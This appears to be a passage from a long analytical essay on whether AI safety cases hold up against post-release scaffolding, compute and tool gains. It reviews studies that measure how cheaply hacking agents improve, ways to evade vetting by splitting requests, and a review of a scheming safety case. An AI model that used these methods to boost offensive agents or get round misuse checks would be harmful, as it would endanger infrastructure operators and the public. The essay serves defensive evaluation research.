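
That figure is less reliable than it sounds. It comes from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, where the closest match is that fine-tuning PaLM on cleaned scientific papers gave a gain of 1,700 on a set of maths problems. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates for this method were implausibly high, and a direct comparison between two models supports only a gain of more than 67. Scientific papers are also very different from state secrets, so neither number is much evidence of what an intelligence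 agency could add.

The gains often work together. Someone attacking the water company might use scaffolding to look for flaws in its software, extra computing power to try thousands of exploits, and a secret list of flaws to decide where to start. Goemans, Altman and colleagues also expect problems from models that keep learning after release. Most current models don't, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

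### How model-level governance fails

Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe three ways non-model gains can defeat a developer's precautions. One is elicitation failure, where the developer can't bring out abilities that other people later find. This is the missing scaffold problem, and most of their paper is about it.

Mitigation failure happens when the developer finds a dangerous ability but can't contain it. Inference gain makes this more likely by narrowing the gap between closed models and open ones, which are harder to safeguard. Goemans, Altman and colleagues note that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). An attacker who can afford the extra tokens may not need to get past a closed model's safeguards.

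The remaining problem, overhang cost, is the expected harm from failing to find an ability. Suppose a red team misses a workable attack on one model in ten, year after year. If a missed attack could once deface a water company's website and can now shut down its pumps, the expected harm has risen even though the red team has not gotten worse. The red team would have to keep improving to support the same safety case.

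### Why stronger models may gain more from scaffolding

Simple aids help less as models improve. A reminder to reason step by step does little for a model that already reasons that way. But Goemans, Altman and colleagues expect complex systems, such as several agents that share a long task and use many tools, to help more as the underlying model improves.

Suppose, for example, that a scaffold splits a break-in among several copies of a model, which have to hand work to each other ten times without a mistake. If each handover succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed in about 11% of attempts. If a better model using the same scaffold succeeds at 98% of handovers, all ten succeed in about 82% of attempts. A red team that tried the scaffold on the weaker model might have discarded it as useless.

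Goemans, Altman and colleagues support their expectation with examples rather than measurements. The main one is a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in autumn 2025. This example shows that attackers build elaborate scaffolding around strong models, but not that the same scaffold would have added less to a weaker model, which is what their claim requires.

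People who hold this view have a stronger argument about how scaffolding spreads. Building a good design takes expertise and money for experiments, but copying one takes almost none of either, because it consists of code and instructions. A company can keep its model's weights on its own servers, but it has no such control over a scaffold somebody else wrote. The red team can copy a published design too, but the design may not be published until after the model's release.

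One objection is that the base model still limits what an agent can do. Big Sleep and other well-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier, so controlling the best models might be enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most capable systems still need a frontier model. They want to keep model-level governance and add other measures to it.

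This reply is better suited to estimating risk than to judging an inability argument. Expected harm depends partly on how many people could use a model for an attack, but an inability argument fails if even one person could. The limit set by the base model therefore still matters a great deal. If a developer can show that a weak model fails at a step that no scaffold or tool can supply, nothing in the paper undermines that finding.

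### A different question for the red team

Because finding the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is becoming too expensive, Goemans, Altman and colleagues would start by having developers ask instead, "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" For the water company, the actor and timespan might be one non-expert with $10,000 and three months.

The question gives the red team a goal it can reach, much like Redwood Research's bounding adversary. To answer it, the developer also has to say which attackers the safety case covers. But the developer still has to guess what other people will publish during those three months. Goemans, Altman and colleagues accept that even this standard may not let a developer anticipate everything others will get out of its model.

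They also want developers to share elicitation work with each other, outside testers and government bodies. Working with a national security agency would help with asset gain, although the results might not apply to another state with different secrets.

Forecasting could fill some of the remaining gap. It looks most promising for inference gain, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between the computing power a model uses and its performance. The effects of scaffolding are harder to extrapolate, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues say that decisions about frontier models can't yet rely much on forecasts.

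### Rules for systems, companies, agents and clouds

The other proposals place duties on others besides the model's developer. System governance covers firms whose products make a model much more capable, such as a company that sells an automated hacking agent to security teams. That company knows its scaffold and can test it with the model, which the developer may never have done. The developer can help by explaining what its tests covered. But regulators would have to find the few firms that matter among a huge number, and an attacker who writes a scaffold at home won't report it to anyone.

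Entity governance concerns how a company makes decisions. For example, a developer could require another review before it lets a released model reason for longer or adds a new agent to a product. This would catch changes made between model releases. Goemans, Altman and colleagues warn that entity governance can turn into box-ticking, that licensing rules can favour established companies, and that the approach works poorly for open-weight models, where no single organisation is responsible.

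Agent governance limits what AI agents may do and how they deal with each other. It could include restricted permissions, an ID for each agent and rules for how agents communicate. It would also include testing several agents together, which can reveal problems that don't appear when a red team tests one model alone. The water company could refuse commands from any agent without a valid ID, though this wouldn't stop an agent that logs in with an employee's stolen password.

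Cloud providers could monitor the computing power they rent out for signs of misuse. A search for software flaws that runs thousands of attempts might show up as a surge in use, and a classifier might flag its content. Goemans, Altman and colleagues think these signals would work best together, with a provider inspecting logs only when both look suspicious and the customer has no verified legitimate purpose. They doubt that an attack would always stand out from ordinary heavy use, and privacy law may rule out some monitoring. Providers also can't see models that attackers run on their own computers.

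None of these measures would stop every attack, so Goemans, Altman and colleagues add societal resilience, the ability of communities to withstand attacks and recover from them. They cite a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Manual controls at the water company would serve the same purpose. These protections still work even if the red team missed the attacker's scaffold, but they aren't evidence that the model is harmless.

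Critics could say that these proposals are premature because they would spread effort thinly over measures that may prove impractical. Goemans, Altman and colleagues concede many of the practical difficulties, but argue that waiting until model-level governance has visibly failed would leave nothing ready to replace it. That is a reason to do the research now, but a developer writing a safety case can't cite measures that don't yet exist. The proposals would also shift some responsibility from model developers to other firms, which is convenient for the developers.

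### Restricting the strongest features

A developer can reduce the number of people who get to search for harmful strategies, instead of searching harder itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor what customers send and receive, and block risky enhancements by restricting features or limiting how often people can use the model. For cyber attacks, a developer could give ordinary customers a model that refuses to write working exploits, and give the full version only to professional penetration testers whose identity it has checked.

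In the earlier example, outsiders who tried 10,000 designs had an 86% chance of finding the rare trick. If vetting cut their attempts to 500, the chance would fall to about 10%. The developer would also know who was making those attempts and could revoke their access.

The drawback is that the developer now has to make a control argument, so the red team has to attack the vetting process as well as look for scaffolding. A criminal could steal a penetration tester's account. He could also write a scaffold that divides the break-in into requests that each look harmless, or develop the scaffold on an open model so that he needs the restricted one only briefly. Strict vetting could also exclude defenders, since a small water company may have no security specialist who would pass the check.

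### Keeping scaffolding private

Researchers could also decline to publish their best scaffolding. Novices who can't design a good agent rely on other people's designs, so this could keep dangerous tools from them. Unlike restricted access, it would offer some protection even when a model's weights are public.

Keeping a scaffolding design secret works only if other people don't find the same design. Users and academics independently discovered step-by-step prompting several times within a few years, so keeping one discovery quiet would have gained little time. With secrecy, a red team would also lose one of its main ways to keep up with attackers, which is reading what others publish.

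Enforcing secrecy would be difficult because scaffolding is cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Regulators could detect spending on that scale by tracking large collections of AI chips. Some enhancements that need fine-tuning cost less than 0.01% of the original training, or under $5,000 for GPT-4. A scaffold may need no training at all. Davidson and colleagues conclude that rules about large training runs would miss these improvements.

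Secrecy could even make the eventual danger worse. If few people work on scaffolding, or if they don't share what they find, easy improvements go unused. Many of these improvements could then arrive at about the same time once someone invests heavily in scaffolding. In the earlier example, gains of 4 points a month used up a 20-point margin in five months. If the designs behind those gains stayed private and then all appeared together, the margin would disappear in a day instead.

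Supporters of early publication also point out that scaffolded agents do much of their work in steps that people can read. If AI is going to become more capable anyway, they would rather the gains came from readable software than from larger models whose workings are obscure.

The case for publishing is strongest when others would soon find the design and the developer can still withdraw the model. It is weaker when the design took unusual skill to find, because secrecy might delay attackers for years. A gradual warning is also worth less once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between publication and secrecy by reporting how well an agent performs without releasing its code. This would warn developers that their tests are out of date, but attackers would also learn that a better design exists.

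### The objection from safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants object more broadly that safety cases were never supposed to rely so heavily on tests of a finished product. Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York argue that a proper safety case begins when development does and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence that it is safe.

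They say that safety cases for frontier AI, by comparison, tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for focusing on the decision to deploy. They also object that the 2024 cyber template gives evidence for one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why that evidence is enough. New scaffolding could undermine this kind of claim.

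Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, remove the ones they can, reduce the others and record the remaining risk. A developer worried about biological weapons could first change its training data to limit what the model learns about them, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and finally add further safeguards. A named person or organisation would decide whether to accept the risk that remained. British regulation generally expects that risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

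This would give a safety case something to rely on besides a failed search. A developer that had kept material about industrial control systems out of the training data would have a reason to expect the model to struggle with the water company's pumps. But a scaffold with a web browser could look up the missing manuals. Developers also can't remove general skills such as programming, because customers pay for them. Recording that the red team may have missed a scaffold stops the developer from treating the probability of a miss as zero, but doesn't make a miss less likely.

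Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of their field's methods won't transfer. Quantitative techniques may not work well on systems as unpredictable as language models, and engineers already doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness are practical for much simpler software.

### Putting the system on trial

Safety engineers also know that writing a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise in justifying whatever its author wanted to do. They call this "paper safety". After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the loss, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to focus reviewers on what could go wrong.

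Clymer and colleagues adapt this idea for AI. They recommend that an independent group of experts write a risk case against the system, and that regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, much as happens before the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. To make the process fair, regulators could fund the outside experts so that at least as much skilled work goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

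Feakins and colleagues doubt the proposal because, they say, authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases rather than be used alongside them. The proposal therefore can't rely on a record of success in other industries, though neither point shows that combining the two would fail for AI.

An opposing team has better reasons to keep looking for scaffolding than a developer that wants to release its model, but it faces the same enormous search. In the earlier example, a weak red team's failed search lowered the reviewers' estimate of the chance that a workable design exists from 50% to only about 47%. If an equally weak and independent outside team also fails, the estimate falls to only about 45%. If both teams instead had a 60% chance of finding such a design if one exists, and both failed,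 the estimate would fall to about 14%, so funding for outside experts matters as much as their independence.

Outside experts can also attack the safety case's reasoning, which doesn't require a better search. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

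The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", which are close to what Clymer and colleagues had in mind. Google DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in the safety case included scaffolding, tools and long-term memory. If a safety case leaves that open, nobody can tell which new scaffold would invalidate it.

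The exercise fell short of a trial. The reviewers examined the existing tests and arguments and did not report a new search for scaffolding. They also had little contact with Google DeepMind and didn't know whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or published it only as research.

METR has had more access, including to unpublished material that Anthropic shared for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. When METR announced the review in May 2026, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

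METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assesses risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It shows that competing developers will cooperate with an outside assessor, but it is about agents that might act against their developers, not attackers who build scaffolding.

Such reviews still depend largely on someone choosing to request them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

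## How much scaffolding adds to a model

A strategy that the red team missed matters less if better scaffolding would add only a little to the model's abilities. A developer could then keep a small safety margin and take longer to react to new scaffolding. It would also help if each new model gained less from scaffolding than the last, but Goemans, Altman and colleagues expect the gains to grow for complex systems of agents. Other researchers have measured the gains, but mostly on harmless tasks, and often in experiments that also changed the amount of computing power.

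### METR's experiment of March 2024

In March 2024 METR published an experiment to help developers judge how much room to leave for later improvements. METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first let a model run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

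METR tested these scaffolds with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 195 tasks such as programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and difficult science questions. It also tested the basic scaffold with earlier versions of GPT-4, including the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions.

With the same basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's extra training at 26 percentage points, about as much as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's work on scaffolding then raised the score from 30% to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Both scores have a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the results are consistent with a gain of anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

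METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. Extra computing power probably explains little of the 8 points. The most elaborate scaffold used about twice as many tokens per step, but every agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and their scores had levelled off by that limit.

The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous tasks. Only two of its 195 tasks were in cybersecurity, and METR had chosen both for being very easy. METR points out that OpenAI had probably trained its models less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which could leave more room for easy improvements. METR had also tried only some of the obvious techniques and expected that substantial gains remained.

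Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of a simple loop called ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold when run with the same model. A red team that downloads a well-known agent can therefore score lower than it would have with a short program of its own.

### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to the break-in at the water company. They asked how far an attacker with little money could improve a hacking agent without help from experts or a stronger model. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, inside an existing agent for capture-the-flag exercises.

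The researchers took their main exercises from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a high school competition. They dropped ten that the agent could not have solved, for example because a task needed a server that no longer ran. They split the other 90 into 54 development tasks, for improving the agent, and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. Before any improvement, the agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts at the test tasks, with at most 20 rounds of acting and seeing the result in each attempt.

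The researchers then tried to improve the agent in five ways:

- Repeated sampling gives the agent fresh attempts at the same task.
- A higher limit on rounds lets each attempt run for longer.
- In prompt refinement, the model reads its latest failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.
- Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at the development tasks.
- In workflow refinement, the model proposes changes to the scaffold, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on the development tasks.

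The attacker's budget was 8 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on Nvidia's H100, which cost less than $36 at cloud prices. Within that budget, the best method, prompt refinement, raised the success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

Unlike METR's experiment, this one tested an ability that a safety case for cyber attacks would address. But it used only 36 exercises, and they were easy. The published margins of error cover variation between runs on those exercises, but not how much the result might change with different exercises. Repeated sampling and longer attempts also raised scores on two harder sets of exercises, with diminishing returns.

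### One attempt compared with several

The baseline of 58% is for one attempt at each task, while prompt refinement allowed as many as 15 attempts within the budget. If the agent had a 58% chance at every task every time, a second attempt alone would raise the success rate to

1 − 0.42² ≈ 82%

which is already a gain of more than 40%. Real tasks differ, since an agent solves some nearly every time and others almost never, so repetition helps less than this. Still, the headline figure mixes the effect of a better method with the effect of having more tries.

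Prompt refinement also beat plain repetition, a fairer comparison because both methods get many attempts. Plain repetition got up to 33 attempts on the same budget, more than twice as many as prompt refinement. So part of the gain came from the scaffold, which here was a single extra request to the model between attempts.

Whether an attacker can try again depends on the target. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues call a target non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer. They call it stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as a live login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. They assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at a stateful target, which rules out both repetition and prompt refinement.

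Three methods remain for stateful targets, and the compute budget achieved less with them. Lengthening attempts stopped helping at 40 rounds, which used about 2.5 GPU-hours. Self-training took 7.1 GPU-hours and improved the agent with only 33 successful attempts to learn from. But too much self-training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

Workflow refinement is the only one of the five methods that searches for a new scaffold, and it used a lot of compute. Each round took about 2 GPU-hours and the final test took 1.3, so the compute budget covered three rounds. The search found better workflows, but scores varied a great deal between rounds because the practice results were too noisy to guide it well. Such a short search is weak evidence of how good the best scaffold for these exercises would be.

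An attacker who practises on a copy of a water company's software can make many attempts there, but may get only one against the real network. A red team that reports only single attempts would miss what the attacker could achieve on the copy, while reporting only the best of many attempts would overstate the attacker's chances against the network.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and that they demonstrate that it has. They compared seven earlier cyber evaluations, including some of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Several allowed repeated attempts, up to 30 in one case, but none used prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement.

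### Better scaffolding at the same token limit

The cleanest measurement on dangerous tasks comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around an unnamed leading model, changing the model's instructions, its command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. With the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

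This gain came from scaffolding, not more computing power. It may be somewhat overstated, because AISI describes the scored tasks in one place as its development set and elsewhere as separate from the tasks it used to improve the agent. If they were the same tasks, some of the gain might not carry over to new ones. On the other hand, two weeks is a short search for a determined attacker.

AISI also found that the better scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a scaffold without such tuning needed. An attacker who paid by the token could therefore make nearly eight attempts for the price of one. A test with a fixed number of attempts doesn't measure this saving.

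More computing power alone can also raise scores substantially. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with 80% probability, based on how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per cyber task lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens.

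AISI finds that newer models gain more from the extra tokens, though how much more depends on the measure. With the same increase in tokens, another recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. That is a much smaller gain in hours than the best models made, but a similar multiple (six times, compared with seven).

A red team can miss more of a model's ability by setting a low token limit than by using a plain scaffold. AISI combines a 2.5-million-token limit with a simple scaffold in its regular tracking of cyber abilities, and acknowledged in May 2026 that this understates what the models can do. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

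### The dispute over commercial agents

Evaluators like METR and AISI spend weeks on a scaffold. AI companies have spent far more time on their commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 2025, safety researchers and others argued online about whether these products get much better performance from a model than a simple loop does.

Some argued that companies build scaffolding products because they work better, and that METR, which doesn't build such products, was a poor guide to how much they could add. Doubters pointed to SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, where Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than a command line and 74% in a fuller setup. They also noted that METR's gains from scaffolding in 2024 were small compared with the gains from OpenAI's training. One of them doubted that the best scaffold of the next three years would help more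 than waiting six months for a better model.

Some of the disagreement was about which tasks to look at. One participant thought scaffolding would matter more for tasks such as running a small shop or using websites than for programming, because developers had put much less effort into training models for those tasks. The same could be true of an attack on industrial equipment.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested how much scaffolding adds to a model on programming and related work. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and its own version of the ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

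Neither commercial agent did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Each model had the same number of tokens in both scaffolds, so the commercial agents were not held back by a smaller token budget. When METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

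But some of the failures looked easy to fix. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed one plan to the end even though the result was poor, and in several runs it used up a limited number of queries without recording the answers. METR thinks small changes could make both agents moderately better. It also notes that people usually supervise these products as they work with them, while its tests run unattended. An attacker could also watch the agent and correct it as it worked.

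After these results, the 2026 post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called METR's scaffold "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, and complained that METR didn't test models in either. Someone from METR replied that METR had tested both, along with other agents.

Other studies do find an advantage for the companies' own scaffolds. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, the model for which METR found no difference, scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's agent software than in the researchers' general-purpose scaffold. The comparison covered only ten scenarios, and the result also depends on how good the general-purpose scaffold was. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train small language models, also found that models did better in their makers' scaffolds than in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold.

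*AgencyBench* suggests that models do best with their own developer's tools because they were trained to use them. If so, some of the advantage comes from this match between model and tools, and would disappear with a different model. But two open models from other companies also improved in Anthropic's software, by 10.6% and 8.6%.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows that a scaffold can affect results by steering agents towards a worse approach, even when they are free to take a better one. Its agents had to reproduce published results by running the original code. When the code failed, agents in Codex usually repaired it, while agents in a scaffold called CORE-Agent rewrote it about half the time. Where agents had tried both approaches, repairs worked in 96% of cases and rewrites in 68%.

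None of these comparisons used dangerous tasks. They suggest that a red team should test a model in at least its maker's own agent and a simple loop, since either may do better and both are easy to obtain.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent gain comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player has to work out each game's rules and goals, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

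The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

More computing power does not explain the higher score, which cost about $19,000 to achieve, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

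OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause two months earlier. The official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

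These results are better evidence that a poor scaffold can hide an ability than that a clever one can add to it. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning preserved and runs them that way in its products, so the adapter mostly removed a handicap. Goemans and colleagues would probably call Sol's forgetfulness a spurious failure, because changing two settings fixed much of it. A red team that follows the developer's recommended settings should avoid this mistake, but one that uses the same plain interface for every model might not.

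ARC-AGI-3 consists of harmless games with fixed rules and clear goals. But breaking into a large network also requires an agent to remember what it has learned over many steps, so a similar fault could hide hacking ability. We can't tell from the ARC Prize scores how much ability it would hide.

A harness from a company other than the model's developer may also have produced a large gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia's harness took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. These two results are not directly comparable, because the score also counts moves, so a model can clear every level and still score below 100%.

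### Do stronger models gain less?

SWE-bench results are the best support for the view that scaffolding matters less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of the benchmark's bugs depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of 4.4 points.

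AISI saw a similar pattern when it compared the best outside scaffold at each date with a minimal one. The advantage was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, a new model in the minimal scaffold still did worse than the best agent of the previous generation. The gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolding has become less useful, scaffold builders have yet to catch up with the newest models, or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

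The last explanation accounts for some of the change, because a model that already fixes 73% of the bugs has only 27 points left to gain. The best scaffold removed about 30% of the failures left by the worst scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 16% for the later models. By this measure, the benefit still shrank, but by about half rather than by more than three quarters.

On ARC-AGI-3, which model seems to have gained more also depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. Preserved reasoning and condensed conversations added 37 points to the score of Astra, the stronger model, and 25 points to Sol's. But Sol's score nearly tripled, while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. Neither comparison is exact, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, partly secret set.

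Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, directly tested how much scaffolding adds to a model. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. Starace compared three scaffolds: a simple loop, a planner whose plan the model then carries out, and a design in which the model plans, acts and rates its own progress. He tested them with three Claude models of different strengths, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before collecting any data, Starace publicly recorded a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

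On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 13 points for the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, and 23 for the weakest, Haiku 4.5. Results on the harder questions contradicted the prediction. Opus had a gap of 28 points, the largest in the study, after Starace left out runs that a software fault had spoiled. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points. On these questions, the design with a planner, actor and rater beat the simple loop only with the Claude models, so the maker of the model mattered more than its strength.

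There are several reasons for caution about the 28-point gap. It falls to 14 points if the spoiled runs are counted as failures. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so the planning steps may not account for the whole gap. Noise alone tends to produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, even when the scaffolds are equally good. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which no serious red team would do. The study recorded how much computing power each run used but did not hold it constant.

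Even so, the difference between easy and hard questions makes sense. A strong model gets most easy questions right in any scaffold, so a better one adds little. On harder questions, it may be just capable enough to benefit from a plan or a second look, while a weaker model would fail either way. An inability argument is about tasks that the model still fails, so SWE-bench, which the best models have largely mastered, is a poor guide to how much scaffolding could add on those tasks.

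### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would put the same scaffolds around successive models and give every combination the same amount of computing power. For a model m and a token limit B, the gain from scaffolding is

G(m, B) = score(m, best scaffold, B) − score(m, basic scaffold, B)

If G falls from 10 points for last year's model to 4 for this year's, scaffolding has become less important at that token limit, and if G rises from 10 to 15, it has become more important. The researchers would repeat the comparison at several token limits, since an elaborate scaffold may help only when it has enough tokens.

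The closest existing study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compares successive models but not scaffolds. It tested three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using one simple scaffold and the same token limits, of 5 to 30 million, for every model. Newer models usually scored higher at large limits, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. The study also drew on AISI's earlier cyber tests, which used a similar procedure. Because it used only one scaffold, it can't show whether newer models gain more from a better one. Starace's study tested several scaffolds, but it didn't compare successive generations or use a fixed budget.

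Scaffolds also go out of date, since one that corrects an old model's mistakes may get in the way of a new model that no longer makes them. The researchers would therefore need to test each scaffold on every model, both unchanged and adapted to that model, spending the same time on adaptation for each model. The unchanged scaffolds would show whether a published design becomes more dangerous when a better model comes out, and the adapted ones would show what an attacker who keeps working could achieve. ResearchGym (2026), a test of agents on AI research, adds that scaffold comparisons are meaningful only when prompts, budgets and web access are the same.

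To be useful for a safety case, the tasks would have to be proxies for dangerous abilities, and hard enough that the newest model still fails many of them. By the earlier calculation, a 5-point difference needs 740 runs of each design to count as significant. Comparing two gains involves four noisy scores instead of two, so each combination of model and scaffold needs twice as many runs, about 1,500, or roughly 6,000 in all. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network with a closed Anthropic model costs $85 a run. At that price, the test would cost about $500,000 at a single token limit.

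## Who finds effective scaffolding first

A gain of 10 or 20 points from better scaffolding undermines a safety case only if attackers get it and the red team's tests did not include it. If the red team finds the better scaffolding first, its test results already include the gain. How far a developer can trust its red team therefore depends on which side usually finds better scaffolding first, as well as on how much scaffolding adds.

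### What each side starts with

A developer's red team can work on a model before anyone else has it. Attackers have tried to get the same early access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The operation tried more than a dozen ways to reach its target, an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

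The red team can also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Attackers using a closed model have to make each request look harmless, which takes effort and restricts the scaffold. Developers usually have more computing power too, although attackers can steal some. Anthropic found one activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the account holder's expense.

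Attackers have more time, since they can keep searching for as long as the model is available. They can ignore the law, and they can learn for certain whether a design works by trying it on a real target. There are also many of them, though many may be poor searchers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people using AI at a live hacking contest and found that poor prompts and missing context often held them back more than the model's reasoning did.

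### Letting a model search for scaffolding

The number of people searching matters less if software can do the searching. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one language model write scaffolds for another. The designing model reads an archive of known designs and their scores, describes a new idea, writes it as a program and checks twice that the idea is new. The researchers' software then scores the program on practice problems. If the program crashes, the designing model gets up to five chances to repair it. The software then adds the design and its score to the archive, and the next round begins.

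In one test, GPT-4 designed scaffolds for the weaker GPT-3.5 over 25 rounds. The tasks were small visual puzzles that required inferring a rule from examples. In the third round, GPT-4 wrote a scaffold that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs built on it. The best design used a feedback method that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those ideas had not scored especially well at first, so a search that kept only the top scorer might have discarded them.

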